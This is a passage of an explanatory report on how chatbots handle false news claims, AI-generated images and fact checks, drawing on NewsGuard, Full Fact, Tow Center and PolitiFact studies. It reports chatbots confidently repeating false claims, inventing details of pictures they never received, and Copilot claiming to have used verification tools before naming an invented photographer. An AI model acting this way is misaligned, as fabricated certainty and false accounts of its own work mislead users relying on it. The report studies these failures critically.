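A chatbot that finds no reliable source can still decline to answer, and chatbots used to do this more often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared how ten leading chatbots responded to false claims in the news in August 2024 and August 2025. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

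Correct answers must also have increased. If 31% of responses in 2024 were refusals and 18% were false, the remaining 51% debunked the claim. A year later that figure was 65%. Users therefore got more correct answers and more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer. For a rumour that someone is about to share, "I don't know" is a much safer reply. Even among the questions that chatbots did answer, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, perhaps because in 2024 they declined many of the hardest ones.

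The size of the increase depends heavily on the month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported false answers at 20%, only slightly above the August 2024 figure, and refusals at 5%. In June 2025 the chatbots repeated false claims in 28% of responses and declined to answer in 12%. NewsGuard tests new claims each month, and some are harder than others, so comparing two Augusts gives weak evidence of a steady trend. The decline in refusals looks better supported than the doubling of false answers. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims.

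Models guess partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing therefore can't lower a model's score, and developers who train for high scores will tend to reward it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its main score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The model is also instructed to answer only when it is confident.

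The test gives models no search, other tools or background documents, so it measures what they know from training and whether they recognise when they don't know something. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, which also include refusals and partly correct answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions, and Grok 4 to about 39%.

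Hallucination rates vary widely among newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. In October it introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. On this version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Carbon also has the highest overall score, so its low rate doesn't come simply from refusing to answer. Developers can evidently build a capable model that often declines to answer rather than give a wrong answer.

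Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the trial, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Jackson and colleagues single out Gemini 2.5 Flash as knowledgeable but unreliable because of its high hallucination rate. In the trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the errors about King Charles, Hopkins and York, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none of the six errors about statements, events and documents. These results fit the reported hallucination rates, but three errors are too few to establish a connection.

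A chatbot's willingness to admit ignorance may help less when a search turns up a convincing fake, because the chatbot then appears to have evidence and has less reason to decline to answer. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test of ten chatbots, Claude had the lowest rate of false answers, at 10%. The Decoder reported that Claude was still one of six that repeated an invented story from a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, which claimed that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

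## Why chatbots misjudge images and video

Most of the wrong answers in the trial were about pictures or video. Answering a question about a picture can involve three separate tasks: recognising what it shows, tracing where it came from, and telling whether an AI tool made it. A chatbot may accurately describe a picture of a burning building but have no evidence of whether the fire was in Glasgow or Tel Aviv, or whether it happened.

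### How a model processes a picture

Before a model processes a picture, software usually cuts it into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. The model processes these numbers together with those that represent the user's question. It learned which visual patterns go with words such as "ambulance" or "flood" from an enormous number of pictures paired with text. With video, it typically works from a selection of still frames.

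The model converts a picture into numbers that represent how it looks. They don't record who took it, when or where, so the model has to infer these details from clues such as street signs and number plates. The numbers are also a poor guide to whether the picture is a real photograph, because developers build image generators to imitate how photographs look. Generators leave flaws, such as garbled lettering, but a model that has learned to describe scenes may not detect them.

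According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), reverse image search tools such as TinEye and Google's image search turn a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint, then look for matches in a database. A match can lead to the news report or old Facebook post where the picture appeared before. Most of the chatbots in the article instead wrote a description of the picture and searched for those words, but many pictures can fit one description. An OpenAI model placed a photograph of a Moroccan house, taken after the 2023 earthquake, in wartime Ukraine. The phrase "Partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" described that photograph and one from Kharkiv equally well.

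A watermark check looks for a pattern of tiny changes that some AI tools make to a picture's pixels. People can't see the pattern, but a matching detector can read it. If the detector finds it, the tool almost certainly made or edited the picture. The part of a chatbot that recognises objects such as ambulances doesn't read these patterns, so the company has to connect a separate detector.

### What a model gets from a link

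OpenAI told Full Fact that the links to social media posts in the prompts were "material to interpreting the results". If the chatbot's software can't open a link, the model has only the address and the question to go on. If it can, the model may get the caption and some replies but no picture, or only a page asking the visitor to log in. Video is probably less likely than a still image to reach the model.

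A model that hasn't received a picture should tell the user, but it may respond as if it had one. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reported that when users asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore an image without attaching one, the chatbots invented a picture. Full Fact asked for facts about pictures rather than restorations, but a chatbot could similarly invent details about a picture when it hasn't opened the link.

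The supposed anti-Reform rally in Wigan is a good test of whether this happened in the trial. The fake shows thousands of people in a large open square, with local landmarks, placards and banners. The post on X described it as a huge crowd at a "Rally Against Reform". Full Fact found that the square doesn't exist and that redevelopment of the town centre had already removed one of the landmarks, the Galleries shopping centre. Some banners were for Mensa and for a society that re-enacts the English civil war. Real anti-Reform events in Wigan had reportedly drawn about 60 people.

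Gemini 3.1 Pro identified this picture as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT identified it as "the East Lancs car boot sale". A model that had received the picture would be very unlikely to describe it as a bus, although a crowded car boot sale might look a little like a rally. Neither answer matches the caption, and a model that had read it would probably have mentioned a rally, even if only to deny that it took place. So the two models probably received neither the picture nor the caption, and either guessed or described an unrelated picture from a search.

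Grok called the rally picture real. That answer fits the caption, so Grok may have received only the post's text, or it may have received the picture too and classified it as real.

OpenAI's objection therefore seems right about Wigan, and it could apply much more widely. All nine of ChatGPT's wrong answers in the first round were about pictures or video. In most of the eight besides Wigan, ChatGPT seems to have repeated the posts' claims, which it could have done from the captions alone.

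The objection probably doesn't explain every visual error. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a traffic jam in Armenia for the Burning Man festival in Nevada. That mistake is much more likely to come from seeing long lines of vehicles than from reading only text about people fleeing Crimea. Grok has also made similar mistakes on X, where users ask about a post directly underneath it. Full Fact could find out how much the links mattered by asking each question twice, once with the link and once with the file.

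If missing pictures did cause many of the errors, the models often answered when they should have reported that they had no picture to examine. Full Fact's list would then provide less evidence than it seems to about how well they judge pictures they do receive. Either way, a user who pastes a link can get a confident wrong answer.

### Fake pictures of real events

Three of the best-known fakes in the trial show events that did happen. These are harder for a chatbot with web search to identify as fake, because the search will confirm the event and the chatbot may treat that as evidence that the picture is real.

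The Ryanair picture is one of these. Full Fact compared it with real photographs and video of the damaged window. In the fake, the whole window frame is missing and broken glass covers the seats. Neither detail appears in the real photographs, and the footwell and oxygen masks look different too. The real window was reportedly acrylic, so the glass alone suggested that the picture was fake.

Full Fact also found an invisible watermark showing that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, yet ChatGPT called it real. This can happen because chatbots have no general ability to recognise pictures they have generated, and OpenAI's watermark detector is a separate service.

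The fake picture of burning ambulances followed an attack on Hatzola Northwest, a Jewish ambulance service in Golders Green, north London. Associated Press' *Vehicles belonging to Jewish ambulance service set on fire in London* (2026) dates the attack to Monday 23 March, while Full Fact gives Monday 24 March. Full Fact pointed out that the fake shows three ambulances, but the attack damaged four. The vehicles are also in the wrong positions, in front of the wrong buildings. When Full Fact ran a reverse image search, Google labelled the picture "made with Google AI".

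In the first round, Grok was the only model with a listed error on the ambulance picture. Its answer was wrong about the picture, but a user who believed it would still have been right that someone had burned Jewish ambulances in London. A fake image of a real event does less harm than one that invents an event, although it can exaggerate the damage or give people reason to doubt that anything happened.

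The picture of the Iranian children's funeral was harder to debunk. Iranian authorities said 168 people died when missiles hit a school in Minab on 28 February 2026. A picture of people leaning over body bags then spread widely, and the MP Zarah Sultana shared it. Full Fact doesn't mention a watermark in its fact check. It consulted Siwei Lyu, an expert in digital media forensics at the University at Buffalo, who noticed that several shrouds carried "identical facial portraits" and that other portraits were featureless smears. Bodies further back in the scene also had more portraits on them, and some people in the crowd had impossible limbs.

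Full Fact also found that the account behind the earliest copy it could trace had admitted sharing an AI-generated image "symbolically". In Full Fact's trial, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified the picture as a real photograph related to the burial. A careful look at the faces might have raised doubts, but a model that mainly matches a scene to a description would find the mourners, shrouds and portraits of children mentioned in the caption.

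Grok also rejected genuine material from the same event. According to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), Grok told X users that real footage from the school showed a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. It told some users that real pictures of freshly dug graves for the victims were from Jakarta, and gave others a different answer. ASL19, which works on internet freedom for Iranians, collected these as individual examples. They show that Grok could accept a fake and misplace real material, but they don't establish how often it was wrong about Minab.

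### Two real fires

A fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station on 8 March 2026. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that a verified Turkish-language account on X posted video of the fire that day, describing it as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. When users asked Grok about the video, it answered that the footage showed "firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building", according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). When another user asked about a genuine photograph of the Glasgow fire, Grok repeatedly answered that it was AI-generated.

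Full Fact matched the video to a clip that Vyro Media had posted and the BBC had used. It traced the photograph to a street near the station by comparing details with other pictures from the scene. Such checks depend on finding another copy or view whose origin is known, rather than judging from the look of the flames whether the fire was in Scotland or Israel.

The models' answers in the trial suggest that they may have searched for fires in Tel Aviv instead. ChatGPT told Full Fact that the clip "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024", and named a street in Tel Aviv. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated the footage to October 2024. Two companies' models are unlikely to have invented the same wrong month, so both may have found the same page. Full Fact didn't trace the source. ChatGPT's answer would be especially hard for a user to doubt, because the outlet, date and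 street make it sound as if someone had compared the two videos.

Gemini 3.1 Pro called the video of the other fire, at a market in the United Arab Emirates, AI-generated. Posts on X and Facebook on 8 June 2026 claimed the video showed Iran destroying energy infrastructure in Tel Aviv. Full Fact found the same clip in an August 2020 Facebook post with a Nepali caption, and matched the road to Google Street View images of the city of Ajman (*Video shows 2020 market fire in UAE, not a recent Iranian attack*).

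An explanation of the clip had been online for nearly three months. When people shared it in March as a fire at Dubai's airport, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced it to Ajman in *Old UAE Fire Video Falsely Linked to Dubai Airport Drone Attack* (Alphonso, 2026). Full Fact also debunked the airport claim. A reverse image search on a frame could have led to either article, but a text search for an attack on Tel Aviv's energy infrastructure probably wouldn't have, because both articles were about Dubai.

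Chatbots sometimes fail even to recognise what an image or video shows. In June 2025 people asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a ruined airport. Its answers variously placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran, and reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. The only text in the video was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic. This was an earlier version of Grok, but the errors about the Glasgow fire are similar.

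### When a match comes with a false caption

Reverse image search would help a chatbot trace images, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Google Lens already searches the web for similar pictures, and Google sometimes adds an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact staff used Lens to search for screenshots from misleading videos they had already debunked. For at least ten clips, the AI Overview didn't identify a fake or contained another false claim about the picture.

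In four of those cases, the summary repeated the false caption from social media. It described a crowd on a beach that appears to be in Goa, India, as people on Dover Beach in England. It also identified a plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India flight that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025. In the other two cases, it placed a burning Indonesian mosque in Barcelona and a December 2023 display of Palestinian flags at Pope Francis's funeral in April 2025.

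Google told Full Fact that it could reproduce some of the errors, and blamed the visual search results. It said Lens had found web pages and social media posts that paired a matching picture with false information, and the AI Overview had drawn on them. This is a convincing explanation for the four repeated captions. A viral picture will appear on many pages with the false caption and perhaps on only one with the original, so a summary of what most pages claim is likely to be wrong.

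A fact checker can avoid this problem by looking at dates. The Nepali post about Ajman was useful because it was from 2020, so the video can't show an attack in 2026. That holds even if the person who posted it was wrong about the location, and however many newer copies carry the false caption. A chatbot could apply the same rule if it had the matches and their dates.

Google's explanation fits some of the other errors less well. Full Fact searched for two frames, taken moments apart, from a clip of the video game Arma 3. The AI Overview identified one as an anti-missile gun system and the other as a SpaceX rocket launch. For different frames of a probable AI fake showing wrecked Russian warplanes, one summary referred to Russian aircraft and another to F-82s, which the US Air Force retired in 1953. These errors look more like guesses based on how the picture looked than repeated captions.

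Full Fact didn't state how many clips it searched for, so the ten failures don't give an error rate. The summaries also changed when staff repeated a search. Still, the investigation is useful alongside the later trial because Lens had the actual picture each time, which rules out missing files as the cause of its mistakes.

### Tests with real photographs and Sora videos

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a more systematic test of how well AI models trace images in 2025, and the Columbia Journalism Review published the results. Researchers gave seven models ten photographs of news events by professional photojournalists and asked whether each picture was real and where it came from. Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) met the test's standard, which was to identify the location, date and photographer correctly.

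The researchers considered this a basic task, because a reverse image search quickly led to published copies with credits. GPT-5 did best, but succeeded just over a quarter of the time. It sometimes appeared to run a real reverse image search, while the other models mostly reasoned from visible details. Grok identified a photograph of floods in Valencia as Venice, Italy, because one person's shirt had "Venice Beach" on it and other clues suggested Europe. Given a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot claimed to have used several verification tools and concluded that "John Smith" had taken it at a cathedral in Moscow.

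Every model also labelled at least one of the ten real photographs as AI-generated, and one OpenAI model mislabelled six. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph from Gaza a fake on the grounds that it couldn't find the picture in reputable news outlets. Its search can't match pictures, so failing to find the photograph was poor evidence that it was fake.

The standard was strict, since a user checking whether a flood picture is from Valencia may not care who took it. The models were better at identifying the location than the date or the photographer. Most could read blurred signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, and a separate test by the investigative group Bellingcat found that some ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at working out locations. That could be useful for a new photograph, because reverse image search can't find earlier copies if none exist.

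The clearest numbers on whether chatbots can tell that AI made something come from NewsGuard. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test with 20 videos that analysts made with OpenAI's video generator Sora, each advancing a false claim. Sora adds a visible moving logo, which the analysts removed from one copy of each video with a free online tool. They uploaded both versions to each chatbot and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which made 40 prompts per chatbot for each version.

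| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo | Disclosed that it couldn't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The gap between the first two columns suggests that the chatbots mostly relied on the logo. Chatbots are fairly good at recognizing logos, though Grok described one marked video as a report from "Sora News", which doesn't exist. Without the logo, the chatbots had to judge the video itself, and they usually failed. All three vouched for a fake video of an airline employee kicking a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat.

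NewsGuard counted refusals as failures, so a failure didn't always mean that a chatbot had called a fake video real. All 20 videos were fake, so a chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. Similarly, a chatbot that called every photograph real would have avoided all the false alarms in the Tow Center's test. A fair test of detection would include both real and fake material and count mistakes on both.

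NewsGuard's analysts uploaded the files, so these results suggest that links don't explain all the failures in Full Fact's trial. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better. A little before NewsGuard's tests, the news agency AFP had found similar failures with still pictures. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) reports that Google's AI Mode called a picture of a fugitive Philippine politician authentic, although its creator had used Google's own image generator. Gemini and Copilot both accepted as real a fake picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that had been made with Gemini.

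People also struggle to recognise AI-generated images. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images 54% of the time when they came from models released since 2025, compared with about 71% for early versions of the generator Midjourney. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Full Fact's staff did better in the cases above largely because they compared pictures with real photographs, searched for earlier copies and checked for watermarks, rather than relying on how the pictures looked.

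### What a watermark check can establish

Three of the four fakes described above contain Google's SynthID watermark, which also works on video and audio. Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and had marked more than 20 billion items with it by late 2025, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. OpenAI adopted it for images on 19 May 2026 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The Wigan and Ryanair pictures appeared after that date. Pictures made with OpenAI's tools in the first three months of the trial would not have had a SynthID mark.

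OpenAI also attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of how a file was made. Some camera makers and news organisations are adopting the same standard, so it can help show that a photograph is genuine as well as expose a fake. The record holds more detail than a SynthID watermark, but taking a screenshot, converting the file or uploading it to some websites can remove it. SynthID is more likely to survive these changes.

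A positive result is strong evidence only that a particular company's AI made or edited at least part of the file. A real photograph of a rally with one altered banner could therefore produce the same result as an entirely invented image of a rally, although Google's dedicated detector can highlight which parts carry the mark. OpenAI warns that its tool can't confirm whether content is accurate or in the right context, or identify who made it.

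A negative result establishes much less, because the picture could be a photograph or could come from a generator that doesn't use the watermark. Compression, cropping and editing can also damage the signal, so OpenAI's tool gives no verdict when it finds nothing. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* is less careful. It says a missing SynthID mark means Google's AI didn't make or edit the picture, but also says the detector can miss the mark after many alterations.

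No watermark check could have corrected the Glasgow or Ajman errors. Both videos were real, and correctly finding no watermark would not have shown where they were filmed.

Of the three chatbots in the trial, Gemini has the most complete built-in check. Users of its app can upload a file and ask whether Google's AI made it, which could have identified the ambulance picture. But Gemini doesn't read other companies' SynthID marks, so for the Ryanair picture, made with OpenAI's tools, it could only have reported finding no Google watermark. A user might easily have taken that as a sign that the picture was real. The check also needs the file itself, and the models Full Fact questioned through the API may not have had the check.

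OpenAI told Chomnalez and Marchl in January that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated. OpenAI's detector is a separate web page where, according to the company, people can upload images, audio files and PDFs to check for OpenAI's own marks. Developers can also build the check into other software. When NewsGuard ran its test, xAI didn't claim that Grok could detect pictures it had generated.

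Until recently, someone with a suspicious picture had to guess which company's tool to try. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026, Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. It detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple due to follow. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The website could have flagged the Wigan, Ryanair and ambulance pictures, but it would probably not have helped with the Iranian funeral, for which Full Fact reported no watermark.

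Full Fact uses these detectors alongside other evidence. In November 2026 it investigated a picture of severe damage to the PIF tower in Riyadh after a Houthi attack. According to Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026), OpenAI's detector flagged the picture, and staff also compared it with official photographs of the real damage.

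## What changed after the fact checks were published

After publishing each article, Full Fact asked the chatbots the same question again. It reported that the models corrected ten of the 60 wrong answers from the first round and repeated six. It gave no individual result for the other 44. It also listed one new error.

| Claim | Corrected | Still wrong | New error | No result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
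| Ryanair window picture | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | |
| Green Party campaign video, taken for a victory celebration | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | | | |
| Number 10 North lease notice | Grok | | | |
| Burning ambulances picture | Grok | | | |
| Katie Hopkins in the Commons | Gemini 2.5 Flash | | | |
| Zohran Mamdani's supposed remark | Grok | | Grok | |
| Artemis II picture of Earth | Grok | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | | ChatGPT |
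| Unite the Kingdom march | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Human chain at an Iranian power plant | | Grok | | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Cost of living protest video | | Grok | | |
| UAE market fire | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | | |
| The other 22 claims | | | | 38 wrong answers |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **1** | **44** |

If Full Fact repeated every question to every model and listed every major error it found, the models stopped making a major error in 54 of the 60 cases, or 90%. But some models may have declined to answer, and Full Fact may not have repeated every question, so the missing results don't count as corrections. The lowest possible correction rate is ten out of 60, or 17%.

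The chatbots corrected 63% of the 16 answers with a known result. The true rate is probably higher, because Full Fact seems to have listed every remaining error it found but gave only examples of corrections.

The models repeated six of their 13 errors about pictures or video and corrected the other seven. They corrected all three errors about statements and documents for which the result is known. These numbers are too small to establish that visual errors are more likely to persist, but such a difference would make sense. The most distinctive words in a question about Katie Hopkins also appear in the fact check, whereas a model asked about a picture has to work out which article is about that picture.

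### Five claims, before and after

NASA's Artemis II mission flew astronauts past the far side of the moon. While they were still in space, a picture of the Earth seen through a window of their spacecraft, Orion, spread online. One caption claimed that it "clearly shows EARTH is NOT FLAT". Full Fact's *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online* pointed out that the window in the picture has five sides, while Orion's real windows have four. The picture also contained Google's SynthID watermark and did not match anything NASA had released.

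Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called this picture real in the first round. Later, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's work to answer correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. The correct Gemini model must therefore have been 3.1 Pro, but Full Fact doesn't list it as wrong about this picture in the first round, so it may have had nothing to correct. However, Full Fact refers to "AI images of Earth" in the plural, and 3.1 Pro had accepted a different fake, of a moon crater with the Earth in the background. If Full Fact meant that picture too, the number of corrections rises to 11.

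In either case, the same article was online for all three Gemini models, and two of them still gave the wrong answer.

The Unite the Kingdom error was about the date of a video. Tommy Robinson, a British activist, organised a march under that name in London on 16 May 2026, and posts captioned "London today" then showed a huge crowd crossing Westminster Bridge. Full Fact explained in *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend’s march* (2026) that the May march had stayed north of the Thames. The march of 13 September 2025 did cross the bridge, and Full Fact found the same clip in posts from that month.

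The date affects how large the movement appears. The Metropolitan Police estimated that about 60,000 people marched in May and 110,000 to 150,000 in September. One version of the post claimed "millions".

ChatGPT and all three Gemini models gave the clip the later date at first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so again after the fact check was published. As with the Ryanair and ambulance pictures, a search would have confirmed that the event happened, but not that the caption was correct. Full Fact also debunked another old clip of the September march, and it doesn't identify in its article on the trial which clip it asked about.

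The fake picture of an Iranian human chain was also related to a real event. After President Trump threatened to attack civilian infrastructure in Iran, there were reports of Iranians surrounding bridges and power plants. The picture appeared to show them around the Bushehr nuclear plant. The image had the diamond-shaped mark of Google's Gemini in one corner and a SynthID watermark. According to Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online*, it also showed the chimney closer to the sea than the dome, whereas satellite images show the chimney further inland.

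Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash all called the picture genuine, and Grok still did after Full Fact published its fact check. Full Fact had seen at least one report of a human chain in Bushehr but couldn't verify it.

A search would probably have found less support for the cost of living protest. A video posted on Facebook on 21 May 2026 showed streets full of people, then a man complaining about bills, immigration and the government. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* reports SynthID watermarks in the picture and sound, flags that merge into each other, and an aerial view that matches no real place in London. Full Fact found no credible news reports of the footage, so its article may have been the only reliable page about the video, and the headline alone is enough to show that the video is fake. Grok was the only model listed as wrong about the video in the first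 round, and it was wrong again in the second.

Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but made a new one. Videos imitating the voice of Beth Rigby, Sky News's political editor, claimed that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass" and that Keir Starmer had banned him from the country. In the first round, Grok correctly denied the ban but accepted the quotation. In the second, it rejected the quotation but wrongly denied that Mamdani was mayor.

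Full Fact calls Mamdani the mayor of New York in its fact check, which is dated 6 March in CIMPLE Explorer (2026), a database of fact checks. If Grok read the article, it overlooked or rejected that fact. It may have dropped the quotation for a reason unrelated to the fact check, so this correction is weak evidence that the fact check worked.

### How a fact check reaches an answer

A chatbot can use a new article only after a search engine has visited the page and added it to its index, the database it searches. The chatbot may miss the article if indexing is delayed or if the article ranks low, since chatbots typically read only a few results.

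The chatbot then has to retrieve the article and apply it to the user's question. This is difficult with a picture, because an article about one fake photograph of Earth doesn't prove that every photograph of Earth is fake. The model has to establish that the user is asking about the same photograph, and it may not be able to if it received only a link that it couldn't open.

On X, Grok can also draw on Community Notes, which are corrections that users attach to posts. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Grok referred to these notes during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025 and that they made its answers more consistent, though it still contradicted itself. In Full Fact's trial, Grok may not have received such notes through the API.

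A developer may also include the fact check in the training text for its next model, which can then reject the claim without searching. This takes months and doesn't help people still using the old model. Full Fact reported corrections "days later", so new training almost certainly played no part in them.

### Would some answers have changed anyway?

Citations are the best evidence that Full Fact's articles changed the chatbots' answers. Full Fact says corrections "often" cited the articles, but it connects only three of the ten corrections to its fact checks: Grok's on the Artemis and ambulance pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on Hopkins. The other seven may also have cited the articles, but if they didn't, chance could explain some of them.

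A model's answers can vary because it chooses its words partly at random. *STALE* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, lists differences in how a company's servers process requests as another cause.

Random variation in a model's answers can look like correction. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question wrong 60% of the time, at random, and someone asks it 100 such questions twice. It will get about 60 wrong in the first round, but it still has a 40% chance of answering each of those correctly in the second, so it will get about 24 of them right. Anyone who rechecked only the first-round errors would report that the model had corrected 40% of them, although it had received no new evidence.

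Of the 40 questions the model answered correctly at first, it would also get about 24 wrong the second time, so its total score would stay the same. One way to check whether random variation produced all the corrections in the trial is therefore to see whether a similar number of right answers turned wrong.

Full Fact lists no answers that went from right to wrong. The one new error it lists, about Mamdani's job, replaced another error. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all ten going from wrong to right would be about one in 1,000. This reasoning assumes that Full Fact also repeated its questions to models that were right at first, and that it listed any new errors. It apparently did repeat the question to at least one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Artemis picture, but it never says it always did this. So random variation probably doesn't explain all the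 corrections, but it could easily explain a few.

The number of answers that would change by chance depends on how much these models vary, and other tests give very different results. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) put 26 prompts about software security to Claude models ten times each. On average, about 81% of a prompt's runs reached its most common verdict. If the chatbots in Full Fact's trial were equally variable, and their first-round errors were their usual answers, about 11 of the 60 errors would have changed by chance. That is close to the ten corrections Full Fact reported, though some of the 11 would have changed to a different wrong answer.

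*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found much more consistent answers. It tested several models on 270 questions, repeating each question ten times, and classed GPT 5.5's answers as consistent on 97% of the questions and Gemini 3.1's on 94%. Its standard was lenient, because a set of answers passed if they were more likely to support each other than not.

Harder questions may produce more variation. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* used questions that people really ask, many of which have well-known answers, such as whether HTTPS makes a website safe. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes a harder task, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro received an introduction, a body and a conclusion from different scientific articles. It detected the mismatch in three of five conversations with the same prompt.

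The examples closest to Full Fact's trial come from Grok on X. When people asked it about the AI-generated airport video in June 2025, it switched between confirming and denying that the airport had been destroyed, "sometimes within the same minute", according to Al-Monitor's (2025) report on DFRLab's study. In 2026 ASL19 found that Grok was also inconsistent about an AI-generated video of people pledging loyalty to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, a son of Iran's Supreme Leader, calling it fabricated in some replies and treating it as real in others. The users' wording differed, so not all of this variation was random, but testing such a model with one question before a fact check is published and one after could give very misleading results.

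Repeating the questions would largely solve this problem. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of how AI models check scientific claims, ran every test three times and reported how often all three verdicts agreed. Full Fact could do the same before and after publication. It could also ask each model the question on the same day with and without the article's text, to separate the article's effect from that of other coverage.

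### The PolitiFact experiment

A team led by Matthew DeVerna of Stanford University ran a comparison of that kind in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims checked between 2007 and October 2024 by PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates political claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating or reply that it didn't have enough information.

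In one condition, the models received only the claim and the name of whoever made it. In another, they also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. The researchers had built a database of 24,451 summaries, and for each claim their software selected the six that seemed most relevant. These included the right one 98% of the time.

They scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, such as "False", precision (P) is the share of the model's "False" verdicts that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the truly "False" claims that it identified. F1 combines the two:

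F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of this score across the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.27 | not tested | 0.90 | not tested |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
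| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

The summaries clearly caused the rise from 0.27 to 0.90, which is too large to be random variation over thousands of claims. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models only had to find the right summary among six and copy its rating, not weigh the evidence. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, still mostly failed.

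The low scores without summaries also make the models look worse than they would to most users, because rating a "Pants on Fire" claim "False" counts as a mistake on this scale even though it would still warn someone not to believe the claim. Even with search and summaries, GPT-4o identified only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, and it probably rated most of the others "False".

The web search results are more relevant to Full Fact's second round, in which chatbots had to find the article for themselves. GPT-4o did much better with search, but it linked to the matching PolitiFact article in only 46% of its answers, even though PolitiFact had published all of those articles before the test, some apparently years earlier. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with search and included a link in just 14 of its 6,137 answers.

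DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news, and all their models are older than the ones in Full Fact's trial. Grok and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited Full Fact's work within days, so some newer chatbots can find a recent article. But the two Gemini 2.5 models were still wrong about the Artemis picture, possibly because of the same failure to find or use a published fact check.

### Scarce sources and later models

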